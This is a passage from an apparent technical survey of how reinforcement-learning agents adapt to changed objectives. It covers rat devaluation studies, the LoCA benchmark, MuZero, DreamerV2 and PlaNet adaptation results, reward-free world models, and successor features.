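In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explain these results by supposing that the brain has both a tree search and a store of learned values. In their simplified version of the task, a rat can press a lever or look in the magazine, the recess where food arrives. The rat earns a reward of 1 for pressing and then looking, and nothing for looking without pressing.

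The tree search stores three facts: pressing delivers food, looking in the magazine then leads to eating it, and eating it is worth 1. If the food becomes unattractive, the value of eating it drops to 0. The next time the search works through the sequence, it computes a value of 0 for pressing as well. The other system stores only that pressing is worth 1. That number doesn't record which food it came from, so it stays the same when the food becomes unattractive.

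Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever system estimates an action's value with less uncertainty. Early in training this is the tree search, which makes better use of limited experience because a single observation can change the value of every action that leads to it. But brains cannot search large trees exactly, and each further step adds error that practice does not remove. After enough practice, the stored value of pressing a lever becomes more reliable than the value found by search, and pressing becomes a habit.

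The same reasoning explains some exceptions to the effect of long training. Looking in the magazine is one step closer to the food than pressing, so it takes less search to evaluate. Well-trained rats remained sensitive to devaluation when they looked in the magazine, though the difference was significant only when researchers pooled several groups of rats. Well-trained rats also remained sensitive when they had learned two actions for two different foods. Learning two actions gives them less experience with each, which reduces the accuracy of the stored values more than that of the search. Daw and colleagues wanted a single explanation for these patterns and did not try to fit the exact response rates.

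Lesion experiments support the idea of two systems. Rats stayed sensitive to devaluation even after long training when researchers damaged the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex made rats insensitive even after moderate training. A well-trained rat that keeps pressing the lever may therefore still be able to work out that pressing gets it something it doesn't want, but the system that could do so is not controlling its behavior.

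### The LoCA test

Experimenters can pause an artificial agent's learning at any time, and they can let it experience a change in one part of its environment without revisiting the rest. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) did both in their Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) setup. They based the setup on neuroscience tests for planning in humans and animals.

LoCA uses the same rewards as the corridor. The reward at one exit, T1, drops from 4 to 1, while the exit on the opposite side, T2, always gives 2. The discount is close to 1, so the exit with the higher reward is the better choice from nearly everywhere. Van Seijen and colleagues used a discount of 0.97, which makes doubling the reward worth up to 22 extra steps, and their gridworld was only 25 squares long and 4 wide. Changing the reward at T1 therefore reverses the best route across most of the grid.

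Training has three phases. In Phase 1, the agent learns under the old rewards until its behaviour and internal estimates settle. In Phase 2, the reward at T1 is only 1, and the agent always starts near T1, behind a one-way passage. It can discover the new reward, but the only way out is through T1, so it gets no new experience of the rest of the grid. In Phase 3, the agent starts from positions where it can explore the whole grid.

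Phase 2 serves the same purpose as making a rat ill away from the lever. If the Q-learner in the corridor were confined to the cell next to the left exit, it would learn that leaving there now gives a reward of 1. Its values for the other four cells would still be based on the old reward, so it would still walk left from the middle of the corridor.

During Phase 3, the experimenters regularly pause learning and start the agent roughly halfway between the exits. They record the fraction f of these runs in which it reaches T2 within a time limit. The score adds up the failures:

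regret = Σ (1 - f_i) × Δ

Here f_i is the fraction of runs that reach T2 at the i-th evaluation, and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. Suppose an agent is tested every 1,000 steps and reaches T2 in 0%, 40% and 90% of runs at the first three evaluations, then in 100% from the fourth onward. Its regret is 1,000 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.1), or 1,700 steps. An agent that reaches T2 in 90% of runs for 17 evaluations and always succeeds afterwards has the same regret, though it hardly needed to adapt. An agent that never learns the new task has infinite regret unless the experimenter sets an end point.

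### Results in the gridworld

Van Seijen and colleagues compared four main methods. The table gives each method's regret in thousands of steps, averaged over ten training runs. The middle column is for agents that skipped Phases 1 and 2 and started on the new task.

| Method | Regret without pretraining | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model with value iteration | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| Learned model with one-state updates | 10.25 | 1.72 |
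| Sarsa(0.95) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |

The methods in the top two rows learn a table of where each action leads and what reward it gives. Value iteration uses this table to recompute the value of every square repeatedly until the values settle. Once the agent has learned in Phase 2 that T1 gives a reward of 1, value iteration updates the whole grid, and the agent walks to T2 from its first evaluation. The agent with one-state updates learns the same kind of table but recomputes only the value of the square it is standing on. In Phase 2 it stands only on squares near T1, so it has to walk around in Phase 3 before it can correct the rest.

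Like Q-learning, Sarsa(0.95) stores values without a model, but it also passes each correction back along the path the agent has just taken, gradually weakening it along the way. This probably explains why its regret is less than half of Q-learning's, though neither method can correct values for places the agent has not revisited.

Agents that perform similarly on a single task can differ sharply in this test. Van Seijen and colleagues added an irrelevant random feature to the gridworld that made the model learner distinguish five times as many states. Without pretraining, its regret rose from 7.29 to 32.98, close to the 30.09 of an ordinary Sarsa agent, but its LoCA regret was still 0.00. Its LoCA regret was also 0.00 when the researchers cut its learning rate to a tenth. The same cut raised Sarsa's LoCA regret from 14.92 to 134.82, although Sarsa's objective and its way of choosing actions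 had not changed.

A regret of 0.00 doesn't count the experience of the new reward that the agent gathered in Phase 2, or the computation it used. Recomputing a whole grid at every step takes far more computation than looking up a stored value. Kool et al. (2018) describe this as a general tradeoff of planning, which can change what an agent does without relearning its model but takes more time and resources.

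### When the model learns the old objective

In another experiment, van Seijen and colleagues varied how far ahead the learned model predicted in one go.

| Model | Regret without pretraining | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts 1 step ahead | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| Predicts 2 steps ahead | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| Predicts 5 steps ahead | 34.51 | 34.77 |

Predicting further ahead helped the agents learn a single task but made them much worse at adapting. A one-step model predicts the result of an action, which doesn't depend on what the agent does next. A five-step model receives only the current state and the first action, so its prediction depends on how the agent is expected to choose the other four. By the end of Phase 1 the agent nearly always heads for T1, and the model learns to predict that it will keep doing so. When the agent later simulates one step toward T2, the model predicts that the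 agent will then turn around and walk back.

The agent would therefore have to update its predictions about the world as well as the reward at T1, because it learned those predictions from behaviour that served the old objective. (Successor representations, which store how often an agent expects to visit each state, usually depend on the old objective in the same way.) After five-step training, the agent's LoCA regret was about as high as if it had skipped the first two phases.

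### Replacing the score with a verdict

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, van Seijen and colleagues dropped the graded score two years later in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), partly for practical reasons. The score depended considerably on where the evaluation runs started and how much time the agent had to reach T2. In environments with chance events, even a perfect agent could sometimes end up at the wrong exit, so it was not guaranteed a regret of zero.

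Their main objection was to measuring retraining in Phase 3 at all. In Phase 2, an agent has to apply what it learned near T1 to places it has not revisited, but in Phase 3 it can visit those places, and nearly any learning algorithm will improve as it does. How fast it improves depends on its exploration and learned features, as well as any planning. A regret above zero therefore shows that the agent failed to adapt in Phase 2, but the size of the regret is a poor measure of how close the agent came to adapting.

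In Phase 2, the method with one-state updates changes nothing beyond the area around T1, but it looks nearly successful because its regret is 1.72, against 39.52 for Q-learning. In a version with ten times as many states, its regret rose to 15.67, slightly above the 14.92 of the ordinary Sarsa agent, which has no model.

Wan and colleagues therefore give a yes-or-no verdict at the end of Phase 2. They measure the agent's average reward from starting points all over the environment and compare it with the best policy's. An agent is adaptive if it comes close to the best in both Phase 1 and Phase 2, and non-adaptive if it does so only in Phase 1. If it never masters the original task, they give no verdict. Phase 3 becomes an optional check for other causes of failure, such as an agent that can't learn the new task under any conditions or a learning rate that has fallen too low for the agent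 to learn much.

This makes LoCA more like the rat experiments, in which the animals had no chance to relearn at the lever. The agent can also train for as long as it needs in Phase 2, so learning the new reward slowly does not count against it.

Wan and colleagues tested three methods with learned models in a gridworld where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only one reached the best policy in Phase 2. It used a one-step model and updated the values of squares chosen at random from the whole grid, so the lower reward could affect values beyond the area around T1. The method that updated only the current square failed, as did the one with a two-step model.

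These failures also show that a higher reward need not mean better adaptation. In Phase 2, a Sarsa agent that had not responded to the change at all still walked to T1 and got a reward of 1. The two unsuccessful model learners had partly responded, but they got 0 because they mostly moved back and forth without reaching either exit. For the method that updated only the current square, a likely reason is that squares near T1 had acquired low values, while those just outside the passage still had high values from Phase 1. The agent would move toward the passage and then turn back.

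One drawback of the verdict is that it is the same for an agent that narrowly misses the best policy and one that keeps walking to T1. It also doesn't help someone who has a trained agent and wants to know how much retraining it will need to be useful for a new task. That person cares about the amount, whatever combination of planning, exploration and features produces it.

### Other ways to measure the cost

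Researchers also use simpler measures, which work with any change of objective and do not need a one-way passage.

| Measure | What it records | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot score | Performance immediately after the change | Overlap between the objectives, general skill, strength of opponents |
| Time to a threshold | Training steps until performance first reaches a chosen level | Exploration, learning rate, the choice of level |
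| Hours of fine-tuning | Training time on the new objective | Hardware, speed of the game, reusable features |

A zero-shot score has the advantage that the agent cannot relearn anything during the measurement. But a high score may only mean that similar moves serve both the old and new objectives, as was probably true of building lines of five and lines of six in Broken Line. A low score can come from lack of skill. The score is easiest to interpret when the experimenter also knows what an agent would get by continuing to pursue the old objective perfectly. In LoCA, that agent would get a reward of 1 at T1, before discounting. Without this figure, the Sarsa agent's result could be mistaken for partial adaptation.

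Time to a threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. If one successful run were enough, the corridor Q-learner that broke ties by going right would count as the faster learner, even though it still preferred left in three of the five cells and the other learner preferred right in all five. Regret is less sensitive to a single lucky run because it includes every failed evaluation.

Exploration can also take up most of the retraining time. The corridor policy that nearly always went left would take a very long time to reach the exit on the right, even if it could learn everything it needed from one visit. An agent with the same stored objective but more random exploration would adapt sooner, and a researcher who looked only at the time might conclude that its objective had been easier to change.

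Starting values similarly affect comparisons with an untrained agent. Van Seijen and colleagues set their untrained agents' initial reward estimates to an optimistic 4 everywhere to encourage them to try each action. They warn that different starting values would change the untrained agents' regret, and therefore any estimate of how much pretraining helped.

Hours of fine-tuning are the most practical measure but the hardest to interpret. The number of games an agent finishes in an hour depends on the hardware and the length of each game. Retraining time also depends on what the agent can reuse from earlier training, which seems to have helped the network trained on ordinary Hex that beat a Misère Hex specialist after retraining. An agent can therefore retrain quickly even if its objective was completely wrong at the start.

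Training a fresh agent on the new objective for as long as the old agent is retrained shows whether the old weights are worth keeping. It doesn't separate the effect of the old objective from that of the old skills, because the fresh agent has neither. One could instead train two agents in the same environment, one on the old objective and one on an unrelated objective that requires similar skills, and then retrain both on the new objective. If the agent with the old objective took longer, that would be better evidence that the objective itself was slowing it down. However, it is difficult to find an unrelated objective that teaches the same skills.

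### Learning about a new reward or writing it in

LoCA requires an agent to notice that its reward has changed. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) point out in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* that the only sign of the change is the rewards the agent receives near T1. An agent that plans well can still fail to notice the change.

Many agents train their models on a replay buffer, a store of past experience that discards the oldest records when it is full. A large buffer still contains many visits to T1 that paid 4, so the model goes on learning from a reward that no longer exists. A small buffer soon loses those records, but it also loses everything about the rest of the environment, because the agent sees only the area around T1 in Phase 2, and the model then forgets how to get to T2. MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2, well-known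 agents with learned models, had all done poorly in LoCA tests. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed the buffer to delete old records only from the neighbourhood of new ones, and they report that agents adapted substantially better. Since this changed the agents' memory of past rewards, their earlier failures had not come from planning alone.

Someone retargeting a search agent can skip this stage by writing in the new objective directly, as with the tic-tac-toe program. Similarly, changing the reward for T1 from 4 to 1 in the reward table of the gridworld agent that uses value iteration would make it walk to T2 without going through Phase 2.

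The same edit would correct the reward table of the agent with one-state updates but leave its stored values for squares across the grid unchanged, so from the middle of the grid it would still head toward T1. The agent with a five-step model would have a further problem even if it recomputed every value, because its model would still predict that the agent walks back to T1 after a step toward T2.

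## Planning with a learned model of the game

The gridworld agents stored their models in tables, so an experimenter could change the reward at an exit by editing one number. MuZero, which DeepMind developed from AlphaZero in 2019, also plans with a learned model. However, its model is a neural network with no entry for checkmate or any other way of winning.

### A search without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out which position follows a move, which moves are legal and whether the game is over. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the rules with three learned functions:

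```
s     = h(observations)    hidden state for the current board or screen
r, s' = g(s, a)            reward and next hidden state after action a
P, v  = f(s)               policy prior and value
```

A hidden state is an array of numbers inside the network. The search starts from the hidden state that h produces and applies g for each simulated move, so its tree consists of hidden states instead of positions. The search selects moves with nearly the same formula as AlphaZero.

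Training feeds the actions from a stretch of recorded play into g for five steps and adjusts all three functions together, moving the predicted rewards toward the rewards received, the priors toward the search's visit shares, and the values toward the results that followed. A hidden state needs to contain only what helps predict these three quantities, which may not be enough to reconstruct the board. With the original objective, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

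MuZero uses the real rules only to exclude illegal moves in the current position. Deeper in the search tree, it doesn't check whether moves are legal or whether the game has ended, so a simulation can run past the end. MuZero still uses its value estimate v at finished positions, where AlphaZero would use the true result.

### What there is to replace

In board games, the only reward comes at the end, and Schrittwieser and colleagues did not train the network to predict reward for these games. The network learns about winning through the value estimate v and, indirectly, through the prior. Because the general design's reward output is untrained here, replacing it would not replace the old objective.

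With its weights frozen, MuZero would therefore play misère chess exactly as it plays ordinary chess, including giving checkmate. AlphaZero would at least avoid giving checkmate when its search reached one, because the rules would score it as a loss. MuZero would fail the test as completely as a model-free agent, even though it runs 800 simulations per move. An experimenter could negate v, but that has the same problem as negating the stored values in Nim.

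Atari games give points throughout, so for them MuZero does learn a reward output that an experimenter could replace. Suppose an agent collects one point at every step. With the discount of 0.997 that MuZero used for Atari, v is about 333. Points then start to count against the player, and the experimenter flips the sign of the reward output but leaves v alone. These are the totals for a search that looks five steps ahead:

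| Plan for the next five steps | Predicted rewards | Discounted v after five steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect points, old reward | +4.97 | 328.36 | 333.33 |
| Collect points, flipped reward | -4.97 | 328.36 | 323.39 |
| Leave the points, flipped reward | 0 | 328.36 | 328.36 |

The search now favours leaving the points uncollected for five steps, but v still assigns a high value to states near them. The agent would probably stay close to points without taking them, much as AlphaZero in misère chess would attack the king without giving mate. The prior would also bias it toward collecting them. In Atari, MuZero played well even when it acted on the prior alone, and using more than about 100 simulations per move did not improve its play further.

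Retraining the reward output takes fairly little work if the experimenter has kept the old games. The recorded actions still lead to the same screens, so only the rewards need relabeling. Retraining the values takes more work because they also depend on how the agent will play from now on. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze reruns the search on old games with the latest network to produce new training targets. A similar method might update the values to match a corrected reward with little new play, but it would change the network's weights.

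The experimenter could also leave the network unchanged and add an outside scorer, a function that takes a hidden state and returns the new reward. This works only if the hidden state contains what the new objective depends on. In Frostbite, the goal of coming closest to 100 points without going over depends on the current score. The score is on the screen, but it has little bearing on how many more points the agent will get, so training does little to make the network keep it in the hidden state. In chess, the number of pawns affects who wins, so a scorer could probably estimate it from the hidden state, perhaps less accurately after several simulated moves. For a goal that applies at the end of the game, the scorer would also have to detect finished games, since MuZero's search doesn't mark them.

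### Two exits on a hill

In 2020, van Seijen and colleagues used the LoCA setup to test MuZero on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a cart with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The hilltop was T1, the exit whose reward drops from 4 to 1. They added T2, worth 2, at the bottom of the valley, where the cart had to come nearly to rest. Close to the hilltop, every action pushed the cart toward T1, so in Phase 2 it could not get away to explore.

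The table gives regret in thousands of steps for the version of MuZero that trained its model three steps ahead. "Noise" is the share of random noise that the researchers mixed into the prior for the current state.

| Agent | Regret without pretraining | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | 12.55 | 7.30 |
| MuZero, noise 0.1 | 20.86 | 5.93 |
| MuZero, noise 0.2 | 15.21 | 2.24 |
| MuZero, noise 0.4 | 19.42 | 4.35 |

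An ideal planner would have a LoCA regret of 0. MuZero's best result was 2.24, well below Sarsa's 7.30, even though MuZero with the same settings learned the task from scratch more slowly than Sarsa did. MuZero had therefore kept something useful from its earlier training.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the noise. At a noise level of 0.1, MuZero's regret was 5.93, which is hard to distinguish from Sarsa's because Sarsa's has a standard error of about 1. At 0.6 and above, MuZero no longer settled on the correct policy. Training the model five steps ahead gave similar LoCA regrets, with a best of 2.46. Since the amount of regret also reflects exploration and learned features, the safest conclusion is that MuZero didn't adapt in Phase 2.

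### Why the lower reward did not spread

MuZero ran 50 simulations per step in this test. Each added at most one state to the tree, so the search could look no more than 50 steps ahead. The exits were 80 to 120 steps from the area where evaluation runs started. Even if the model had predicted the new reward at T1 perfectly, the search could not have reached it from there, so it had to rely on the predicted value v. Doubling the number of simulations made little difference.

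Wan and colleagues explain why v stayed out of date. When MuZero plays, it stores the value that its search computed for each state. It later trains v on the rewards from the next few steps plus the discounted stored value of the state where those steps end. For example, a state might be ten moves from T1, with a discount of 0.97 and a training target that covers five moves. The agent earns no reward on those moves, and the state they lead to has a stored value of 4 × 0.97^4, or 3.54, so the target is 0.97^5 × 3.54, or 3.04. After the reward drops to 1, the correct value of going to T1 from the original state is 0.76. But in Phase 2 the agent never returns to this part of the hill to store a new value, so the target remains 3.04 however often it trains on the old record.

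The gridworld agent with one-state updates had a version of this problem, since it corrected only the value of the state it was in. Reanalyze would replace the stored values with newer ones. But near T1 the targets also include the rewards in the old records, which would still be 4 unless someone changed them.

Van Seijen and colleagues suggest another possible cause. In the gridworld, models that predicted several steps at once adapted badly because they had learned the agent's old habit of heading for T1. MuZero's g doesn't have this fault in the same form, since it predicts one step at a time and takes each action as an input. But v estimates future reward assuming the agent keeps choosing moves as it has been, so it depends on the old policy in a similar way. The Mountain Car experiment doesn't separate this cause from the stale training targets.

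### How accurate the model is away from the old policy

Even g may depend on the old policy, because it was trained only on play by an agent pursuing the old objective. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then fed sequences of actions into the learned model and compared the total reward it predicted with the total from the real game.

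For the agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over a step or two and grew as the sequences approached the length used in training, ten steps for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five for Breakout. The researchers also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the errors were larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became less varied. The paper plots the errors but doesn't state their values.

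In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the policies that the same agents learned later. If a model evaluates a better policy for the same objective inaccurately, it could easily do the same with a good policy for a different objective.

He et al. then tested a search close to what someone would need to retarget MuZero. They replaced the value network with random playouts inside the learned model and gave every action the same prior, so neither the value estimates nor the priors carried the old objective. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, even though the reward was still the one the agents had been trained on.

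Restoring the learned prior reduced the errors, at least in Cart Pole, where the researchers measured this. The prior kept the search close to actions that the agent often took, where the model was more accurate. This creates a dilemma for retargeting, because the prior also favours the old objective.

The problem may be milder in board games. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero could use its learned model of Go in searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training, and that it played as well as a search with a perfect model. But those searches used the original prior and objective, so the result doesn't show how well the model would predict games in which a player is trying to lose.

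### PlaNet and DreamerV2

Van Seijen and colleagues also tried PlaNet, an agent that plans without a value function. During play, it generates many sequences of actions, predicts the rewards for each and refines the most promising ones. It never learned the original Mountain Car task, probably because the exits were too far away, so its LoCA regret could not be measured.

In 2022, Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet on an easier task. They also tested DreamerV2, which trains a policy on experience simulated by its learned model and then acts from that policy. The task was a version of Reacher, in which the agent sees an image of two connected bars and moves them so that the tip rests on a target. They put two targets in opposite corners and surrounded one of them, T1, with a one-way boundary.

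Both agents learned to go to T1 while it had the higher reward, but neither switched to T2 after Phase 2. The researchers tried a range of settings and two ways of handling the replay buffer. They either kept all of the agents' past experience or emptied the buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions. The second method gave the agents an advantage, since they would not normally know when the reward had changed.

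Maps of the predicted rewards show that agents with the old records still in the buffer went on overestimating the reward at T1. They also did poorly in Phase 3, when they could explore everywhere again. DreamerV2 remained stuck at the worse target even after much longer training. In a later experiment, DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, where the true reward was 1. Since T2 was worth 2, even a perfect planner using this model would have gone to T1.

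Agents whose buffers had been emptied predicted the reward at T1 correctly but got the rest of the environment wrong. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because a neural network uses many of the same weights for different places.

A simpler kind of model avoided both problems. Wan and colleagues built an agent that represented each state of Mountain Car with a few active features out of many, so learning about one state affected few others. The agent planned from states it had visited recently and adapted almost perfectly. A version with neural networks did not adapt as well, and with longer training in Phase 2 its model eventually stopped predicting the reward at T2.

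### Keeping the transitions and discarding the old reward

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues designed a replay buffer that deletes old records only when they are near new ones. To decide what counts as near, the agent first acts at random and trains a network to give similar codes to states one action apart. PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of steps, and deleting single steps would leave gaps, so for these agents the researchers blanked out the old reward and kept the rest of the record. The model could then still learn how the bars move, but not that T1 was worth 4.

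This fixed the problem for PlaNet and DreamerV2 in Reacher. Both came close to the best possible return in Phase 2, and DreamerV2's predicted reward at T1 fell to about 1. DreamerV2 also adapted in a harder version where the targets moved between episodes. In Mountain Car, a simpler agent with neural networks adapted while storing about 30,000 steps, whereas the best ordinary buffer stored 4.5 million and the agent using it failed to adapt.

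Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested the buffer fix only on changes in reward, in tasks where random exploration was enough and a target was about 25 actions away. They caution that DreamerV2 may need a different way of planning for longer tasks. They report no test with MuZero, and the buffer alone would not refresh MuZero's stored values for distant states.

Some agents with neural models can adapt to a changed reward, although the results up to 2022 suggested otherwise. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) draws the narrower conclusion from the LoCA results that learning a model and searching with it do not guarantee that an agent can revise outdated predictions while keeping valid ones. It also calls a local change of reward a narrow test of that ability.

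Writing the new reward directly into the model would avoid the buffer problem. PlaNet has a separate reward predictor and no value function, so replacing the predictor with a correct one should redirect its planning immediately, as long as the rest of the model is accurate. DreamerV2 would still follow its old policy until it had trained a new one, though it could do that training inside its model.

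### World models trained without a reward

A designer can also leave the reward out of training altogether. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained a model called PLDM on recordings of an agent's observations and actions, with no rewards. One network turns each image into a code, and another predicts the next code from the current code and an action. (If the first network gave every image the same code, prediction would be perfect and useless, so extra terms in the training prevent this.)

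The objective enters only when the agent plans. The experimenter supplies an image of the goal, and the planner looks for the actions a that minimize

cost(a) = Σ ‖code of the goal - predicted code at step t‖

The sum runs over the steps of the plan. A new task requires a new cost, but no change to either network. Sobal and colleagues inverted the sign of the cost so that the agent would avoid the given state instead of approaching it. In their summary, they rated PLDM's transfer to this task as good and that of HIQL and CRL, two model-free methods that had learned to reach any given goal, as poor. Flipping the sign fails for stored values, but it works here because the cost doesn't depend on assumptions about later moves and the planner uses it to work out a new plan.

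This flexibility came with weaker performance on the ordinary task. In one test, a dot had to get from one room to another through a single door. With good training data, PLDM reached the goal in 79.6% of trials, while the five model-free methods ranged from 86.0% to 100%. When the recordings contained no trips through the door, PLDM's success rate fell to 34.4%. Four of the other methods did worse, but the fifth still reached 100%. Training without a reward keeps the old objective out of the model, but the model still depends on what the agent in the recordings did. If that agent was pursuing one objective, its recordings may contain few of the situations that matter for another.

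The codes must also contain whatever the new cost depends on, as with an outside scorer for MuZero. PLDM predicts codes rather than full images, so it may discard details that a future objective would need. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) uses the same arrangement, with a goal image, a model trained without rewards, and a cost measured by the distance between codes. A goal image is a natural way to specify a place or an arrangement of objects, but a chess game can be lost in countless positions. A misère version would need a scorer that recognizes all of them, as well as a model of the opponent.

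In *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (September 2026) freeze a trained world model and use a second network to generate small corrections to its weights from a few episodes in the new environment. They tested this method on families of simulated robot tasks that varied in physics, the robot's body and the reward. With only seconds of new data, it did better than further training the model in the usual way. But they had already trained both networks to adapt to other tasks in the same family, so the result doesn't show how the method would handle a kind of objective that the family did not include.

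## Agents trained to take the objective as an input

The model-free agent in the corridor had no place for a new objective. If a designer makes the objective an input and trains the agent on many objectives, its choice of move becomes

move = g(s, θ(R₁, ..., Rₙ), R′)

where R₁ to Rₙ are the objectives it practised. Such an agent can switch objectives with frozen weights and without looking ahead.

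### Practising many goals

Suppose the corridor agent stores a separate value for each combination of cell, action and goal exit. Before each training run, the designer picks one exit as the goal and sets a reward of 1 for leaving there and 0 for leaving by the other. The agent then updates only the values stored under that goal. With a discount of 0.9, after training, going left from the middle cell is worth 0.81 when the goal is the left exit, and going right is worth 0.66. When the goal is the right exit, the two values are swapped. If an experimenter changes the goal from left to right after training, the agent turns around at once without working out a path, because it has already practised reaching both exits.

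In larger environments, a neural network replaces the table. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value function approximators, which are networks that estimate value from a state and a description of a goal. A goal-conditioned policy takes the same inputs but outputs an action directly.

The corridor agent's table has no entry for the goal of staying inside for twenty steps. A network would still produce an output, which might be sensible if the new goal resembled the old ones, but it would not have been trained to choose the right action. HIQL and CRL, for example, transferred poorly from reaching states to avoiding them.

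The chess team that Zahavy and colleagues trained also takes part of its objective as an input. All the players share one set of weights, and an input label sets which player the network acts as. One label is for a player rewarded only for results, while the others are for players also rewarded for differing from their teammates. Changing the label changes which side the network tends to castle on, its pawn structures and its preferred openings. But the labels are arbitrary codes, so a label not used in training would not describe any objective. The search also uses the same label for both sides, so each player plans against a copy of itself.

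### Predicting what will happen instead of what it is worth

An agent can handle a wider range of objectives if it learns what its actions lead to and leaves the worth of those results to be filled in later. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that does this. It describes each step by a list of numbers φ, called features, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

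r = φ · w

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The weights w state how much each feature is worth, so they hold the objective. The agent learns ψ(s, a), the total of each feature it can expect after taking action a in state s and then following a fixed policy, with later features discounted. The value of the action is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal for which food and water become more or less desirable as it gets hungry or thirsty. Suppose a rat turns left or right twice in a maze and reaches one of four boxes:

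| Turns | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 5 |
| Left, right | 4 | 0 |
| Right, left | 3 | 3 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 |

The rat trains while hungry, so w is (1, 0). It learns to go left and then right for 4 units of food. If it went right first, it would then go left and get 3 units. Ignoring the discount, the successor features at the first junction are (4, 0) for going left and (3, 3) for going right.

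The rat then becomes thirsty, and w changes to (0, 1). Going left is now worth 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and going right is worth 3 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. The rat turns right and then left, and gets 3 units of water. Only w has changed, and the rat has not simulated a route or walked the maze again. A rat that stored only the values 4 and 3 would have turned left and found no water.

### Old policies inside the predictions

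The thirsty rat still misses the box with 5 units of water. Its prediction for going left is (4, 0) because a hungry rat that goes left takes the food next. The prediction is correct only if the rat goes on behaving as it did in training. If someone put the thirsty rat at the left-hand junction, it would go to the water, but from the start it doesn't reach that junction.

The older successor representation, whose features are visits to each state, also depends on the policy, since *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines it for a given policy. In the corridor, an agent that always went left predicts that it will turn back after a step right, so lowering the left exit's reward doesn't make it go right.

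Barreto and colleagues reduce the problem by storing successor features for several policies, each trained on a different objective. When w changes, the agent computes the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest single value, a step called generalised policy improvement. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022) writes the result as a policy that takes a state and a weight vector, so w is an input, as the goal exit was in the corridor.

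Suppose the rat also trains while thirsty. Under this second policy, its successor features at the first junction are (0, 5) for going left and (3, 3) for going right. The table shows what the rat does when it uses both sets.

| Food and water weights | Left | Right | Reward obtained | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
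| (-1, -1) | -4 | -6 | -4 | 0 |

In the third row, food and water count equally, so a box with some of each is best. The rat goes right to reach it, although both of its trained policies go left. In the last row, the rat should avoid both food and water, so the empty box is best. Neither trained policy goes there, so the rat goes left and ends up with 4 units of food. A planner with a map of the maze would have found the empty box.

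Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy does at least as well on the new objective as each stored policy would, apart from an allowance for errors in the estimates. The last row satisfies this, since the two stored policies would get -4 and -5. They also limit how far the agent can fall short of the best policy when the stored policies are optimal for their own objectives. Leaving out estimation errors, the shortfall is at most

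2 / (1 - γ) × φ_max × distance from w to the nearest trained w

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. Take γ as 0.9, φ_max as 1, and weight vectors of length 1. An agent's total reward then lies between -10 and +10, so no policy can fall short by more than 20. The formula already gives 20 at a distance of 1, and negating every weight moves w a distance of 2. An agent trained on one objective therefore gets no guarantee at all for its inverse.

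### Tests of successor features

In one of their experiments, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones on its way to a goal. The rewards for three classes of object changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 successive tasks. The agent's average return was more than twice that of another method that reused old policies, and that method's return was roughly twice that of Q-learning. The agent estimated w from the rewards it received and kept training throughout, so these figures reflect fast retraining as well as the immediate effect of a new w.

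The other experiment used a simulated arm with two joints. Barreto and colleagues defined 12 target positions and trained the agent on only four. Its performance also improved on the other eight, although it had no policy trained for them. But the features were the negative distances to all 12 targets, so the agent had learned to predict how close it would come to the test targets before it was tested on them. The result shows that an agent can act on new weights for familiar features, but not what happens when the features leave out something the new objective needs. For example, if the maze also contained salt, no weights for food and water would send the rat to it.

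The agent can learn the features instead of getting them from a designer. In the four rooms, versions of the agent that learned their features from the first 20 tasks reached good performance sooner than the version that was given exact features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that no weighting of the features reproduces exactly, though such guarantees can still be too loose to be useful.

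### Changed rewards and changed layouts in people

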